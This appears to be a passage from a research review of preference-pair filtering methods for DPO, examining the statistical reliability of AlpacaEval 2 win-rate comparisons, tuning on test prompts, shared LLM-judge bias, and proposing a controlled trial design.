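The standard error is 1.3 points for a win rate of 17% on 805 prompts, and about 1.9 points for the difference between two such models if their errors are independent. The formula strictly applies to raw win rates with all-or-nothing verdicts, but it is a reasonable guide to length-controlled ones. The table applies it to some of the main comparisons, where a "clear" difference is one well over two standard errors.

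| Comparison | Source | Difference (points) | Standard error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO over DPO, Mistral-7B | Gao and colleagues | 12.0 | 2.0 | clear |
| Selective DPO over DPO, Llama-3-8B | Gao and colleagues | 6.7 | 2.0 | clear |
| MixDPO over DPO, Llama-3-8B | Pang and colleagues | 5.1 | 1.6 | clear |
| MixDPO over DPO, Mistral-7B | Pang and colleagues | 2.5 | 1.2 | borderline |
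| BeeS over full dataset, instruct model, Llama responses | Deng and colleagues | 4.1 | 2.4 | doubtful |
| BeeS over full dataset, base model, UltraFeedback | Deng and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.9 | doubtful |
| Lowest-margin 10% over all pairs, Skywork | Qi and colleagues | 2.4 | 2.0 | doubtful |
| Lowest-margin 10% over random 10%, Skywork | Qi and colleagues | 1.0 | 2.0 | doubtful |
| Selective DPO over DPO, Llama-3-8B | Pang and colleagues | −0.5 | 1.4 | doubtful |

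BeeS beat the full dataset in all four of its main settings, and the lowest-margin pairs beat random ones on all four datasets. This consistency is some evidence that even the doubtful differences may be real, although all the results come from the same 805 prompts.

The standard errors in the table are also probably too large, because both models answer the same prompts. Suppose one model wins 20% of its comparisons and the other 17%, and their results differ on 15% of the prompts. The standard error of the difference is then 1.4 points instead of 1.9. Teams could easily calculate this from the judge's verdicts on each prompt, but published win rates alone are not enough.

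However, the formula leaves out variation between training runs. Suppose repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Combining this variation with the sampling error of 1.9 points gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the difference between two methods, so a five-point lead falls from 2.6 standard errors to 1.8. Most of the comparisons in the table rest on a single run per method, so even the clear differences are less certain than they look.

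Repeating only the evaluation can also change the result. Two tables in Pang and colleagues' paper give different raw win rates for some of the same methods. Selective DPO on Mistral has a win rate of 5.47% in one table and 3.73% in the other, and SimPO on Llama has 14.04% and 13.17%.

The second of those tables also gives an oddly small standard error for MixDPO on Llama, 0.92 points instead of the 1.70 given by the formula. Fourteen of the table's 16 standard errors match the formula almost exactly, and the other exception is Selective DPO on Llama, with 1.76 instead of 1.62. An error of 0.92 would fit a win rate of about 7%, so it may be a copying mistake or come from another run. The correct value would not cast doubt on MixDPO's 20-point raw lead over DPO, but the mismatch is a reason to check the underlying verdicts.

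### Tuning on the test and sharing a judge

A benchmark score is too high on average if the developers chose their settings using the same benchmark. Suppose five thresholds are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent error of 1.3 points. The highest of the five measured win rates will be about 1.5 points above the true value, on average. The effect is smaller when every threshold is tested on the same prompts, because the errors are then partly the same.

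Gao and colleagues suggest tuning Selective DPO's cut-off with an evaluator such as AlpacaEval 2. They chose their own cut-off using ArmoRM's scores on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Pang and colleagues compared three thresholds for MixDPO on AlpacaEval 2 and used the best one for their main result. Tuning and reporting on the same prompts can inflate a score, because the chosen setting may have done best partly by luck. The best MixDPO threshold led the next best by 8 points, which is too much for luck of this kind to explain. But Pang and colleagues don't compare thresholds on Arena-Hard, where MixDPO did worse than DPO on Llama. The two benchmarks use different kinds of prompts, so the threshold's lead on AlpacaEval 2 and MixDPO's worse result on Arena-Hard could both be real. Developers could avoid inflated scores by tuning on half of the prompts and reporting results on the other half.

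Another kind of circularity arises when similar LLMs rate the training data and judge the results. GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, and models from the same family usually judge the trained models. Suppose GPT-4 favours numbered lists. Pairs in which only the better-rated response has a list will tend to have wide rating margins, so a filter that keeps those pairs trains the model to write lists. A related judge then gives the model higher scores for those lists, and its win rate would rise even if people found the answers no more useful.

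Filtering by implicit margin does not avoid this, because the scoring model was trained on labels based on GPT-4's ratings. Li and colleagues found mild favouritism of this kind in Arena-Hard. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, GPT models ranked slightly higher than in human votes and Claude models ranked lower. Adding Gemini as a second judge reduced the bias.

### Small and ageing models

The models in the main benchmark comparisons have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. If Gao and colleagues are right that larger models can use more of the difficult pairs, the best cut-off for a much larger model could be far less strict. Newer annotators might also separate many pairs that GPT-4 rated as ties, and so change which pairs count as low-margin.

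### A trial that would decide the matter

A decisive trial would fix the data budget. Every method could choose 30,000 pairs from the same pool of 60,000 and train for the same number of updates. The trial would need to separate near-ties from pairs with negative margins, because most filters remove both. It could compare:

- a random selection
- a selection without negative-margin pairs
- a selection without near-ties
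- a selection that includes near-ties but uses them only for SFT
- a selection without near-ties, with equally long SFT on chosen responses from clear pairs

Each method would get the same number of tuning runs, on prompts not used in the final test. At least one model should be much larger than 14 billion parameters.

The sampling formula can be used to calculate how many prompts a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at the 5% significance level, the standard error of the difference must be about 1.1 points. If training runs vary by 1 point, each method gets five seeds, and two methods' results differ on 15% of the prompts, the test needs about 2,000 prompts. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, it could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

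Several judges from different model families should compare the answers in both orders, and none of them should have rated the training data. Researchers should publish answer lengths and ask each model for some shorter and some longer answers, so that length control does not have to extrapolate. People should judge a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced them. Several people should also label the near-ties in the training data to show how often the original labels match the human majority.

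Finally, the trial should include tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. Marking should accept a correct answer in any reasonable format, because strict format requirements contributed to Selective DPO's low GSM8K score on Mistral.

If removing only the negative-margin pairs gave most of the benefit of filtering, near-ties would not be the main problem. If near-ties were the main problem, training without them should beat training on a random selection of pairs in human ratings and on checkable tasks, not just in LLM-judge scores. If SFT on clear pairs worked as well as SFT on near-ties, MixDPO's gains would not depend on the near-ties.
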